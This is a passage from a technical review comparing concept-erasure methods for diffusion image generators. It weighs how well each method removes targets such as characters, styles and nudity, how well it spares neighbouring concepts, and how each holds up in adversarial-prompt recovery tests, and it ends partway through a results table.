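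SuMa needs both the Concept Ablation loss and its mapping and reference losses. For Van Gogh's style, the recovery rate was 79% with Concept Ablation alone, 76% with the mapping and reference losses alone, and 5% with all three. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that changing the layers' outputs is enough to erase one vector, but that erasing several also disturbs the steps by which the generator turns noise into a picture. Concept Ablation's loss on the noise prediction guides those steps towards another concept. When they replaced Concept Ablation with UCE, recovery rates for four targets were between 47% and 54%.

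### How well SuMa erases

Nguyen and colleagues tested four categories: subclasses (English springer, garbage truck and golf ball), celebrities, Van Gogh's style, and single characters (Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse and R2D2). STEREO, the strongest competing method at preventing recovery, also finds several vectors for the concept but pushes them away instead of mapping them onto a reference. The table gives recovery rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in two tests, CCE and UnlearnDiff, followed by FID, which is 17.04 for the unedited model.

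| Category | SuMa | STEREO | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclasses | 12%, 8%; FID 18.33 | 5%, 5%; FID 27.33 | 86%, 73%; FID 17.15 |
| Celebrities | 9%, 18%; FID 17.94 | 2%, 3%; FID 26.33 | 89%, 65%; FID 16.74 |
| Van Gogh's style | 5%, 7%; FID 17.18 | 0%, 0%; FID 28.04 | 84%, 79%; FID 16.57 |
| Single characters | 17%, 19%; FID 22.34 | 3%, 5%; FID 27.04 | 97%, 93%; FID 16.93 |

MACE preserves image quality but does little to prevent recovery of the erased concept, while STEREO prevents recovery but greatly reduces image quality. SuMa comes close to the better of the two on both measures, except for single characters, where its FID is about five points above that of the unedited model. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to longer training, 750 steps instead of 500. But in describing their set-up, they report using 750 steps for the subclasses, whose FID stayed near 18, so the explanation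 is doubtful. Characters are also the targets that a company is most likely to need erased.

In an ablation, removing the reference loss raised FID by 0.9 for subclasses and by 2.1 to 2.4 for the other categories, and lowered recovery rates by at most three percentage points. Holding the reference in place therefore improved image quality considerably and made the target only slightly easier to recover.

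None of these figures directly measures the effect on neighbouring concepts. Nguyen and colleagues computed FID on 5,000 pictures from general captions, so a good score doesn't show that the generator can still draw other cats after Grumpy Cat is erased. The reference loss gives little reason to expect that it can, since it protects only a few general vectors per layer and no particular neighbour. Other mapping methods can damage neighbours. DUO, for example, trains the generator on pairs of edited pictures. When Nguyen and colleagues used it to turn Grumpy Cat into a grumpy dog, the generator drew other cats as dogs too.

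### Mapping and partial removal give the same result

PARSE, the method of Saha and colleagues, removes only the part of the target outside the reference subspace, while SuMa maps the target onto that subspace. Both give the same result for a target vector t. If P is the projection onto the reference subspace, the part of t outside it is (I − P)t. Subtracting this part leaves Pt, which is also where SuMa's mapping loss sends t.

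The two edits could still treat other vectors differently. Suppose an edit multiplies a layer's outputs by a matrix M, and that M makes both of SuMa's subspace losses zero. M then leaves the reference alone and deletes the part of each target vector that lies outside it. These two conditions fix what M does to every combination of target and reference vectors. The M closest to the identity leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged, which gives

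M = I − NNᵀ,

where the columns of N are an orthonormal basis of the deleted parts. This is exactly PARSE's matrix, and CARE's hard form for a single target, so it has the same drawbacks.

In practice the results differ because SuMa changes the weights by training, which may not find the smallest change, and because the projection has no equivalent of the Concept Ablation loss. The references differ even more, since SuMa uses a few learned vectors that represent something general, while PARSE starts from tens of thousands of ordinary words.

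Like CASE, mapping has little effect when the reference is very close to the target. When the two are 10 degrees apart, the mapped vector points in nearly the same direction as the target and keeps 98% of its length, so later layers may well process it as they would the target.

### Double Projections

UCE minimises the sum of its errors on targets and neighbours, so it can increase the error on a neighbour to reduce the error on a target. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on this damage in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*. If a preserved concept overlaps with the target under an inner product that depends on all the listed concepts, UCE changes the preserved concept by at least a corresponding fraction of the target's change.

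This conflict arises only when the target is a linear combination of the preserved concepts, so similar concepts don't always conflict. Otherwise, some matrix W satisfies both of UCE's sums exactly, and the overlap in the theorem is zero. A penalty that keeps W close to W₀ can also cause errors on the preserved concepts. UCE's formula needs such a penalty, or some other fix, when the list has fewer concepts than the text vectors have entries, because the matrix it must invert then has no inverse.

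Double Projections, a two-step method from Zhang and colleagues, replaces the compromise with a rule that preserved concepts must not change.

The first projection chooses the destination. Let the columns of S be the text vectors of concepts that the target may safely turn into. The substitute for the target c is

c* = S(SᵀS)⁺Sᵀc,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which works even if some columns are redundant. This is the same kind of projection as in SuMa, but Double Projections applies it once to the text vectors, whereas SuMa projects the keys and values of each layer separately.

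The second projection limits the weight change. Let q be the part of c that is perpendicular to all preserved concepts. For any text vector e, the edited layer gives

W e = W₀[e + (q·e / q·q)(c* − c)].

A preserved concept e has q·e = 0, so its output stays the same. For the target c, q·c = q·q, so the output becomes W₀c*. The edit needs no training and takes a few seconds.

If the safe concepts and the preserved concepts span the same subspace, c* − c equals −q. The formula in brackets then deletes the direction of q, which is partial removal applied to the text vectors.

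A different substitute can make the edit change other text vectors much more. The largest change to any text vector of length 1 is ‖c* − c‖/‖q‖. This ratio is 1 at every angle between the target and its neighbour when the substitute is the projection onto the preserved concepts. With a substitute of length 1 that is perpendicular to both the target and its neighbour, the ratio is 2.4 at 37 degrees and 8.1 at 10 degrees. This is a concrete reason to use the first projection, which Zhang and colleagues describe as optional but useful for keeping the update small.

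If the target lies within the span of the preserved concepts, q is zero and Double Projections cannot change the target, whereas UCE would split the error between erasure and preservation. When many concepts must be preserved, Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only the strongest directions of the preserved set. They prove that the damage to a preserved concept is then at most proportional to the largest singular value among the directions left out.

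The main experiment erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. Each target had a single fixed substitute, such as a temple for a church or a cat for an English springer. Because the method uses a fixed substitute directly, this experiment tests only the second projection. On average, a classifier recognised the target in 0.8% of pictures, down from 85.9%, and its accuracy on the nine other objects fell by 2.4 percentage points. With UCE, it recognised the target in 7.8% of pictures, and its accuracy on the other objects fell by 6.7 points. With ESD, the figures were 7.2% and 19.5 points.

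Most of UCE's disadvantage in erasure comes from two targets, golf ball (56%) and cassette player (12%). UCE's published code edits only the last word of a name, so it replaces "ball" with "sphere" and leaves "golf" unchanged. Over the other eight objects, UCE averages about 1.3% and Double Projections 0.8%. Double Projections is still clearly better at preservation on those eight, with an average loss of 1.9 points compared with 5.0 for UCE.

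The other objects still lose something because the edit is guaranteed to preserve only the particular text vectors on the list. In a real prompt, the text encoder adds information about each word's position and mixes the words together, so the vector for "church" is never quite the one on the list. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in FLUX, a newer image generator, by editing the embedding layer, where each word still has a fixed vector. The other objects then lost 0.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for UCE. The paper's text gives UCE's loss as 23.9, but its table shows that 23.9% is the share of pictures in which the target was still recognisable after UCE's edit. That share was about 1% for Double Projections.

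Even in FLUX, the pictures of other objects changed, with an average FID relative to the originals of 8.7 for Double Projections and 14.1 for UCE. If the protection had covered every word of the prompts, the pictures would have been identical. The ten objects are also very different from one another, so they do not show how the method treats similar concepts. The artists in a second experiment are somewhat more alike. After erasure, the target's style remained recognisable in 11.7% of pictures with Double Projections and 14.5% with UCE, while recognition of the other four styles fell by 0.5 and 1.1 points, respectively.

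### Rotating the weights instead

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, object to adding any correction to the weights W, because an added matrix changes the lengths of W's columns and the angles between them. They argue that a concept depends mainly on the columns' directions, and that picture quality depends on those angles. In a test with the prompt "cat", halving the cross-attention weights had almost no effect, whereas rotating all columns together changed the animal. Rotating each column separately ruined the picture. The evidence is thin because it consists of a few example pictures of one concept.

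Their method, OCE, multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing any length or angle. In its simpler version, OCE minimises the same two errors as UCE, but only over matrices of the form RW. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a known solution:

1. Put the current outputs of the targets and the preserved concepts into a matrix A, and the desired outputs into a matrix B.
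2. Compute the singular value decomposition BAᵀ = LΣKᵀ.
3. Set R = LKᵀ.

Unlike the other mapping methods, OCE uses a rotation, so it can't map a target onto a neighbour and also keep that neighbour in place. The target u and its neighbour v are 37 degrees apart, and any rotation preserves that angle. If u lands exactly where v was, v must move 37 degrees. Sun and colleagues note a related limitation, that pictures may fall between concepts instead of matching the intended substitute.

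Nor does a rotation destroy any information, so the erasure depends, as with CASE, on later layers keeping their old weights.

Sun and colleagues prefer a second version of OCE for erasing many concepts, because the exact destinations assigned to different targets can conflict. This version uses one subspace for the targets and another for their substitutes, called anchors. For one target u and one anchor v, the erasure term penalises the dot product between the rotated target Ru and the component of u orthogonal to v. That component points along m = (0.6, −0.8, 0), so it is again the one that PARSE deletes.

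On its own, this term would turn u to −m, which is perpendicular to the anchor. A preservation term, which covers the words of a large set of general captions and chosen neighbours, limits the rotation. If the preservation term has weight 1 in every direction, an erasure weight of 2 turns u exactly onto v and moves v a further 37 degrees. A larger erasure weight turns u past the anchor. The destination therefore depends on the balance of the weights as well as on the anchor. Sun and colleagues set the erasure weight separately for each task, from 500 for art styles to 1,500 for a group of ten celebrities.

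In Stable Diffusion, OCE edits only the keys, whereas AdaVD edits only the values. OCE therefore changes where in the image a word has influence, but not what the word contributes there.

The results are better than the geometry might suggest. Sun and colleagues erased each of ten classes, including horse and deer, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to classify the generated pictures. On average, CLIP recognised the target in 2.7% of pictures after OCE, 8.5% after MACE and 13.5% after UCE. For horse, with deer as the anchor, the rate was 0.35%, and accuracy on the other nine classes fell only from 98.50% to 98.39%. Even if the entire loss had been in deer, accuracy on that class would have dropped by only about one point. This tests a close neighbour rather directly, but the measure is coarse because a changed deer still counts as correct if CLIP matches it to deer better than to any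 other class.

OCE also works well with many targets. The next table shows how often a detector recognised celebrities after Sun and colleagues erased 100 of them at once. OCE took 4.3 seconds to erase all 100.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% |
| MACE | 8.0% | 91.6% |
| OCE with exact destinations | 7.6% | 91.4% |
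| OCE with subspaces | 3.4% | 94.4% |

In the last two rows, the subspace version did better on both measures than the version with exact destinations, which supports using a subspace. But the 100 other celebrities in the test are the same ones the edit explicitly protected. The test therefore shows that OCE can preserve a long list of named neighbours, but it didn't measure the effect on faces outside that list.

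Sun and colleagues also measured recovery for nudity. In the Ring-A-Bell test on Stable Diffusion, the recovery rate was 98% for the unedited model, 39% after UCE and 5% after OCE. Another round of edits against adversarial prompts lowered OCE's rate to 0%. In FLUX, where they edited embedding layers instead of keys, OCE lowered the rate only from 93% to 43%.

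## Which neighbours to protect, and how close the reference should be

The published advice on which concepts to include in a reference subspace looks contradictory. Nguyen and colleagues want a reference close to the target, because a shorter move changes the weights less. But Upman and colleagues got their worst results from the anchors most closely related to the target.

### How close is too close

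SuMa, the mapping method of Nguyen and colleagues, learns a new word for the target over 500 steps, starting from the word "toy", and takes its reference vectors from early in that process. They normally use the vector from step 50, and they compared it with the vectors from steps 30 and 70 and with the target's general term, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat. The table gives the recovery rate and then the FID. The unedited model has an FID of 17.04.

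| Reference | Subclasses | Celebrities | Van Gogh's style | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 30 | 9%; 19.11 | 8%; 18.34 | 5%; 18.82 | 17%; 23.96 |
| Step 50 | 12%; 18.33 | 9%; 17.94 | 5%; 17.18 | 17%; 22.34 |
| Step 70 | 56%; 17.32 | 67%; 17.92 | 37%; 17.05 | 83%; 17.74 |
| General term | 18%; 18.27 | 17%; 18.02 | 11%; 18.21 | 15%; 23.34 |

At step 30 the vector has little to do with the target, but by step 70 it nearly produces the target. Mapping the target onto the step-70 vectors therefore hardly moves it, and the reference loss protects vectors that still look much like the target. The good range is narrow, since twenty more steps out of 500 raise the recovery rate for subclasses from 12% to 56%. The right step probably depends on the concept, the starting word and the learning rate. In one example the edited model turned Grumpy Cat into a cat toy, which suggests that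 the starting word was still present in the reference.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how far the target's vector is from the early vector and from the written general term. The last column gives the recovery rate they report for each target with SuMa's normal settings.

| Target | Distance to early vector | Distance to written term | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 14% |
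| English springer | 0.72 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Grumpy Cat | 0.98 | 1.22 | 16% |
| Garbage truck | 1.05 | 1.28 | 3% |

The early vector is closer to the target in all four cases, but it improves image quality only modestly. Compared with the general term, it lowered FID by about one point for Van Gogh and the single characters and made almost no difference for the other two categories. Distance also doesn't predict recovery across these four targets, since the garbage truck had the most distant early vector and the lowest recovery rate.

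Another reason not to choose a reference too close to the target is that more of the target remains after projection. Projecting a target of length 1 onto a reference at angle θ moves it by sin θ and leaves a vector of length cos θ. If the angle shrinks from 76 to 60 degrees, the distance moved falls only from 0.97 to 0.87, while the remaining length grows from 0.24 to 0.50. Until the angle reaches 45 degrees, bringing the reference closer increases the remaining length by more than it reduces the distance moved.

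### Anchors that resemble the target

CARE uses anchor concepts to reduce the weight of shared directions in the part it removes. Upman and colleagues tested four kinds of anchors by erasing Bruce Lee while trying to preserve Tom Cruise. They measured erasure by Bruce Lee's CLIP score and preservation by Tom Cruise's FID, where lower is better for both. The best anchors, which they describe as blind and disjoint from the target, scored 17.19 and 6.53. Related anchors did worst, at 22.88 and 9.98. Random anchors weakened both erasure and preservation, and unrelated anchors mainly harmed preservation. AdaVD, which uses no anchors, scored 18.95 and 11.72 in the same test, so even related anchors gave Tom Cruise some protection.

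They attribute this to the protected subspace, which absorbs the target's own direction when the anchors are too close to it. SuMa fails at step 70 for the same reason. If the target is horse and the reference includes pony, protecting pony protects most of what is specific to horses.

Absorption explains the weaker erasure but not the higher FID, because an edit that leaves more of Bruce Lee in place should also change Tom Cruise less. The FID may be higher because CARE removes a value's whole component along its chosen direction, even when the vector that defines this direction is very short. If the anchors cover nearly everything in the target, the remaining direction may consist of incidental details that other faces share.

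The test is small, with 15 prompts, ten images per prompt and one random seed, and it compared anchors on only one target and one neighbour. The gap between related and disjoint anchors is still much larger than the differences Upman and colleagues found when they varied the number of anchors. With two anchors, the CLIP score was 17.96 and the FID 6.13. With four to ten, the CLIP scores ranged from 16.44 to 17.34 and the FIDs from 5.72 to 6.53. A few anchors may be enough because they cover most of what all faces have in common. In the earlier example of horse and its n neighbours, the shared part contains n/(n + 1) of the generic animal content, which is 67% with two neighbours and rises only to 91% with ten.

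The two pieces of advice are compatible because a reference can be close to the target for different reasons. In the horse example, references along the generic animal content a and the horse-specific content h are both at 45 degrees to horse. Mapping horse onto the first leaves a generic animal, while mapping it onto the second leaves only the horse-specific content. SuMa benefits from closeness as long as the early vector is close because it represents "robot" or "cat". An engineer can't determine this from distance alone.

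### Choosing the number of dimensions

The anchors don't fully determine the reference subspace, because the engineer also has to choose how many of their directions to keep. CASE, the method of Moon and colleagues, sorts the directions of its recorded vectors by singular value, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … . It keeps the smallest number k for which

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≥ τ.

The threshold τ is 0.95 for both the concept and the reference subspace. If five directions account for 70, 20, 6, 3 and 1% of the total, CASE keeps three. It would keep two with a threshold of 0.90 and four with 0.99.

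How well a given threshold protects neighbours can depend on how much they have in common. Suppose nine neighbours share a generic component of length 3, and each also has its own component of length 1, with all these components perpendicular to one another. One direction, mostly generic, accounts for 91% of the total squared length, and each of the eight directions that distinguish the neighbours accounts for only 1.1%. A threshold of 0.95 keeps the generic direction and four of the other eight. If the generic component had length 1 instead, the same threshold would keep all nine directions.

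Adding directions to the reference usually shrinks the part of the target outside it, and never enlarges that part. For a reference of r random directions in a D-dimensional space, the outside part of a unit target vector has expected squared length 1 − r/D, which falls to zero when the reference fills the space. Real neighbours overlap with the target more than random vectors do, so adding them shrinks this removable part faster. This is the difficulty with retaining a vocabulary of about 40,000 words, as PARSE does.

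Moon and colleagues saw this effect when they erased Pikachu with references made from 0, 6, 9, 20 and 30 other characters, using six prompts for each. With no reference, the edit removed Pikachu almost completely but badly damaged the other characters. As the reference grew, the edit gradually became less effective at removing Pikachu.

Retention improved as the reference grew to about nine characters, then levelled off. But the test always measured retention on the same nine characters, which are exactly those in the standard reference. Larger references added characters from a separate pool, which the test did not measure. The levelling off therefore doesn't show that nine are enough, because a longer list might have helped retain other neighbours.

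### Text or activations

The vectors used to build the subspaces also affect how quickly the target returns. In the Pikachu experiment, it returned rapidly when Moon and colleagues built both subspaces from text vectors and more slowly when they used activations. A prompt's text vector stays the same, whereas its activations vary with the layer, the denoising step and the unfinished image.

Activations also did better in the classifier test, where each linear classifier learned to distinguish the six short target prompts from 54 prompts for nine other concepts. The table gives recall, the share of new, more varied target prompts that the classifier recognised.

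| Subspace built from | Artists | Characters | Celebrities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 text vectors | 10.7% | 16.0% | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| 6 activation vectors | 58.0% | 67.5% | 67.4% | 64.3% |
| 600 activation vectors | 58.8% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 65.8% |

The six activation vectors are a random sample from the 600. Like the text vectors, they can span at most six dimensions, so the roughly fivefold difference does not come from having more vectors.

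The edit results are stronger evidence than the test, because the test did not measure false positives. On average, the target still appeared in 39.2% of pictures after text-based edits and in 13.9% after activation-based edits. Retention was nearly the same, at 61.3% and 60.6% respectively.

However, the activations have to cover enough variation. When Moon and colleagues ran only one denoising step instead of ten, the target appeared in 74.1% of pictures. With ten steps and only one random starting image per prompt, the target appeared in 8.8%, but retention fell to 53.1%. With so little variation, the concept subspace probably included details of particular pictures that the neighbours also need.

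Moon and colleagues also made erasure more effective with both kinds of subspace by replacing the six short Pikachu prompts with 6 to 50 more varied, natural ones. Adding more prompts reduced retention for the text version but improved it for the activation version. An engineer who finds that neighbours are poorly preserved could therefore try describing the target better before enlarging the reference.

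### Searching for the neighbours most at risk

Moon and colleagues chose their reference by hand and acknowledged that this is difficult when a target overlaps with many similar concepts. They used no reference for nudity because nudity has no comparable concepts in its category. Retention in a related test was 40%, compared with 61% for the unedited model.

*Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (Bui, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) suggests which concepts such a reference could contain. The study generated 200 pictures per concept before and after an erasure and compared their CLIP scores to find which concepts changed most. Erasing nudity damaged "men", "women" and "person" but had little effect on "bamboo". Erasing the garbage truck damaged "boat", "car" and "bus". Many methods try to preserve the rest of the model by protecting a neutral prompt such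 as "a photo", but erasure affected neutral prompts only moderately. Protecting "person" instead while erasing nudity preserved other concepts much better.

Their method, adversarial preservation, searches for the most sensitive concept during training. Let ε be the original model's noise prediction and ε′ the edited model's. For a target e and a neutral prompt n, the method adjusts the edited model to minimise

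max over a of [ ‖ε′(e) − ε(n)‖² + λ‖ε′(a) − ε(a)‖² ].

The first term maps the target to the neutral prompt. The second, weighted by λ, measures how much the edit has changed the word a. Each training step searches for the word that has changed most, then applies an update meant to restore it.

The search depends on its list of candidate words. Bui and colleagues took the 100 words closest to the target, by the cosine of their text vectors, from a list of 3,000 common English words. For the garbage truck, these included "truck" and "bus", but also "divorce" and "yeah". When the candidates came instead from the text encoder's vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, with meaningless ones removed, a classifier recognised the preserved objects in 69.2% of pictures, up from 63.8%. But increasing the number of search steps from two to eight lowered this share to 54.1%. A more thorough search should find concepts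 at greater risk, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the method.

In their follow-up study, *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) also used the search to choose which concept to map the erased one to. They collected 25 objects in five groups, such as the English springer with four other breeds of dog. When they erased an object by mapping it to an empty prompt, the damage was mostly confined to its own group. But the model got worse at drawing two objects, the oboe and the bell cote (a small bell shelter on a roof), whichever object they erased. Even before any erasure, the model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time. A list of concepts to protect may therefore need to include those the model already draws unreliably, as well as close ones.

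The damage was also asymmetric. Erasing one object could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. A single angle between two vectors can't explain this, because removing either vector takes the same share from the other. But it can happen with subspaces if, for example, one concept's subspace is a line inside another's plane. Removing the plane then deletes the first concept entirely, while removing the line leaves part of the second.

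Bui and colleagues then mapped the same object to seven destinations. Mapping it to a synonym did the least damage but also erased the least, much like SuMa's step 70. Unrelated words did no better than an empty prompt. Of the destinations that erased the object effectively, the one that preserved the most was a close relative that was not a synonym, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck. In all five groups, such relatives also preserved more than the general term did.

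Their method, adaptive guided erasure (AGE), replaces both n and a in the formula above with a single searched concept, which may be a mixture of several words. This concept is the destination, and the edit also protects it. The search favours concepts that the edit changes a lot, which tend to be close to the target. It also favours concepts far from the edited target's current output, which rules out synonyms. Since the two aims can conflict, λ partly determines how close the destination is.

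The next table compares the methods when each erased five of ten object types at once. It gives the share of images for which a classifier's top prediction was the requested object, averaged over four choices of which five to erase.

| Method | Erased objects | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 23.4% |
| MACE | 0.7% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial preservation | 1.4% | 55.2% |
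| AGE | 1.9% | 73.6% |

AGE preserved far more than adversarial preservation and erased slightly less. The improvement suggests that the choice of destination matters a great deal, although AGE also changes which concept it protects. As in the main test of Double Projections, the objects are too different to show much about close neighbours. *GrOCE* (2025) instead uses a graph of dependencies between concepts to decide which connections to cut.

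### Separating closeness from dimension

These comparisons change several things at once. SuMa's general term differs from its early vectors in distance, in meaning and probably in the number of dimensions it spans. The subspace spanned by CARE's related anchors may also differ from that of its disjoint anchors in ways unrelated to closeness.

A better experiment would vary the angle while keeping the dimension fixed. Let t be the target's vector and n a direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The reference could be the k-dimensional subspace spanned by cos θ · t + sin θ · n and k − 1 further directions perpendicular to both t and n. Its overlap with the target would then depend only on θ, so k could vary without affecting it. Double Projections would suit this experiment because it takes separate lists of concepts for the destination and for protection, so either can vary while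 the other stays fixed.

The experiment would also need references made from real concepts, since two references at the same angle can share different things with the target. Synonyms would supply references that share the target's own features. References that share more general features could come from the groups of Bui and colleagues, which rank four relatives of each target by closeness. Engineers could match the two kinds of reference by angle and dimension, then measure the recovery rate and the retention of neighbours left out of the reference. As the angle shrinks, recovery should rise equally for both kinds if closeness itself is the problem, but much more for the synonyms if Upman and colleagues are right about absorption.

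## How damage to neighbours and recovery of the concept are measured

CASE leaves every vector in its reference subspace unchanged. But when Moon and colleagues used it to erase cartoon characters, even the characters in the reference became harder to recognise, appearing in 59.8% of the pictures that should have shown them, down from 66.3%. Preserving a subspace doesn't guarantee that the pictures stay the same. CASE's reference can omit up to 5% of the recorded variation, its guarantee does not cover the keys, and the other words of a prompt pass through the same edited weights.

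Only experiments can show whether an edit spares the neighbours, and whether sparing them makes the target easier to recover. The results depend a good deal on how researchers measure damage and recovery.

### What the usual measures miss

Researchers often compute FID on pictures from general captions, as Nguyen and colleagues did for SuMa. FID summarises each set of pictures by the average μ and covariance Σ of features from an image-recognition network, and equals

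‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

If an edit changes only 1% of the pictures, the overall average moves by 1% of the distance those pictures moved. FID's first term squares that shift, so the term is a ten-thousandth of what it would be if every picture had moved as far. General captions seldom mention SpongeBob or Luigi, so an edit could ruin both characters and hardly affect FID.

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested seven erasure methods in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. After MACE erased cartoon characters, its FID was 12.99, slightly better than the unedited model's 13.20, but the share of recognisable pictures for words related to the targets fell from 57.8% to 38.3%. FID could improve because here it measured how close the pictures were to real photographs, and an edit can happen to bring them closer.

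Comparing the pictures with the unedited model's own output avoids this problem but still doesn't measure damage to the neighbours. ESD and SLD (which steers pictures away from the target during generation) both had an average FID of 4.48 by that measure. But related words remained recognisable in 50% of pictures with SLD and 26% with ESD, compared with 59% before the edit.

The CLIP score is too coarse to distinguish closely related concepts. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased dog breeds from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 25 pictures of each of 94 breeds and labelled them with a classifier trained to tell breeds apart. The table gives the results of erasing the Chesapeake Bay Retriever. NLCE is their method, and RECE repeats an edit similar to UCE's several times.

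| Method | Target breed recognised | Other breeds recognised | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100% | 100% | 34.97 |
| NLCE | 16% | 79% | 34.70 |
| RECE | 0% | 61% | 34.10 |
| AdaVD | 0% | 61% | 35.03 |
| UCE | 4% | 49% | 34.14 |
| MACE | 0% | 43% | 33.49 |

With AdaVD, the classifier no longer recognised about 40% of the pictures of other breeds, but the CLIP score rose slightly. A picture of the wrong retriever apparently matches the breed's name almost as well as a picture of the right one. The score fell clearly only when the damage was much worse, as when RECE erased ten breeds at once and accuracy on the others dropped to 20% and the CLIP score to 30.05.

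Linear probes, which researchers use mostly on text vectors, can miss nonlinear traces of the target, as He and colleagues showed when they tested LEACE. Suppose one coordinate of the edited vectors is +1 for half the horses, −1 for the other half and 0 for every donkey. The coordinate averages 0 for both animals, so logistic regression does no better than a constant guess, but squaring the coordinate separates them perfectly.

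A probe can also understate how well removal worked, since after CASE it may recover a target that the generator no longer produces. Probe results therefore can't replace checking the generated images.

### The comparison in the CASE paper

The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB) checks the pictures directly. Its 33 targets are ten characters, ten painters, ten celebrities and three kinds of unsafe content. A language model wrote about 10,000 varied prompts for each target, because users rarely ask for just "a photo of Pikachu". A face classifier with a reported accuracy of 98% identifies the celebrities. For characters and painters, HUB uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. On labelled test pictures, this model was right 83.2% of the time for characters and 82.5% for styles.

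The CASE paper uses ten of these targets to compare CASE with seven other methods. For each target except nudity, Moon and colleagues measured three rates:

- how often the target appeared in response to the 10,000 prompts;
- how often the nine other concepts in HUB's category remained recognisable, with 1,000 pictures of each;
- how often the target appeared in response to 1,000 adversarial prompts from the Ring-A-Bell test.

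The next table gives the averages for Mickey Mouse, Pikachu and Buzz Lightyear.

| Method | Treatment of the shared part | Target detected | Neighbours retained | Target recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | None | 0.855 | 0.663 | 0.425 |
| Receler | No subspace, trains add-on modules | 0.006 | 0.152 | 0.010 |
| AdaVD | Removed when the gate opens | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.341 |
| UCE | Mapped onto a substitute | 0.011 | 0.482 | 0.011 |
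| CURE | Kept, based on text vectors | 0.463 | 0.583 | 0.295 |
| CASE | Kept, based on activations | 0.077 | 0.598 | 0.114 |

The detector probably errs mostly by missing targets, since it found one in only 0.6% of Receler's pictures. Misses lower every rate, so comparing each method with the unedited model is more informative. AdaVD kept all of the unedited model's retention, CASE 90%, CURE 88%, UCE 73% and Receler 23%.

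The two methods that keep the shared part retained most of the neighbours, but they left more of the target than the others did, especially CURE. AdaVD, which aims for the smallest change, retained the neighbours best but had the highest recovery rate of the five methods. Surprisingly, UCE removed the characters almost as thoroughly as Receler and retained about three times as many neighbours.

But UCE's result is not enough to establish whether mapping is the better approach. For painters, UCE left the target in 37% of pictures and retained only 14% of the neighbours, while CASE left it in 21% and retained 60%. Results can thus differ as much between categories as between views. The comparison also leaves out SPLINCE, SuMa, PARSE and CARE.

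Moon and colleagues rank the methods by the harmonic mean of four numbers: retention, one minus each of the other two rates, and exp(−FID/20). CASE comes first for characters with 0.683, ahead of AdaVD with 0.655 and UCE with 0.654. An edit that removed the target completely and left the neighbours and FID unchanged would score only 0.73. The ranking depends on weighting the four numbers equally, and AdaVD would lead if only target detection and retention counted.

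### Recovery depends on the test

The recovery rates in the table are averages across very different characters. The unedited model produced Buzz Lightyear for only 4% of the adversarial prompts, so a low rate for him is weak evidence of erasure. Excluding him, the average recovery rate was 62% for the unedited model, 48% for AdaVD, 43% for CURE, 17% for CASE and about 1% for UCE and Receler.

Adversarial prompts can recover a concept that ordinary prompts no longer produce. After AdaVD erased Elon Musk, the detector found him in none of the pictures from the 10,000 ordinary prompts, but adversarial prompts still produced him 66.7% of the time, compared with 68.8% in the unedited model.

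A method's recovery rate can also change greatly from one test to another. The table below gives the rates for nudity in five tests.

| Test | Receler | AdaVD | UCE | CURE | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 20.7% | 70.1% | 42.7% | 59.2% | 2.7% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 56.0% | 16.0% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 4.0% |
| Noise-based probing | 46.7% | 70.0% | 43.3% | 60.0% | 3.3% |
| CCE | 59.2% | 76.1% | 51.4% | 32.4% | 23.2% |
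| UnlearnDiff | 93.2% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 34.7% |

CASE had the lowest rate of these five methods in every test, but its rates ranged from 3% to 35%, and AdaVD's ranged from 16% to 100%. A low rate in one test therefore shows only that one kind of attack failed.

CASE had no reference for nudity, so these results can't show whether protecting neighbours makes a target easier to recover. For targets with a reference, Moon and colleagues report results only from the Ring-A-Bell test. Among the characters, CASE's recovery rate in that test ranged from 1% for Buzz Lightyear to 24% for Pikachu.

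### Neighbours outside the list

As in the Pikachu experiment, the nine concepts scored for retention are also CASE's reference, so the main comparison measures only how well CASE preserves neighbours that an engineer has named. AdaVD has no reference, so its score is unaffected. Moon and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and two of them, including the first author, had helped design HUB.

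Another of their experiments suggests that erasure can damage unlisted neighbours. They erased up to 100 artists at once without any reference and measured the CLIP score of other artists' styles. With CASE, this score fell from 25.1 after one erasure to 19.6 after a hundred. With CURE, it stayed at 25.7 throughout, but CURE hardly erased the hundred targets, whose score was 26.4. With AdaVD, it was 17.2 after just one erasure, which is hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where AdaVD retained painters as well as the unedited model did.

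Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, tested the effect of the list directly. They used the training method SPARE to make a generator replace football fields with the moon, and varied which other scenes the training had to retain. The table gives the change in CLIP score for some of the scenes.

| Scene | Default list | Only sports scenes listed | No sports scenes listed |
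|---|---|---|---|
| Football field (target) | −9.9 | −15.2 | −14.6 |
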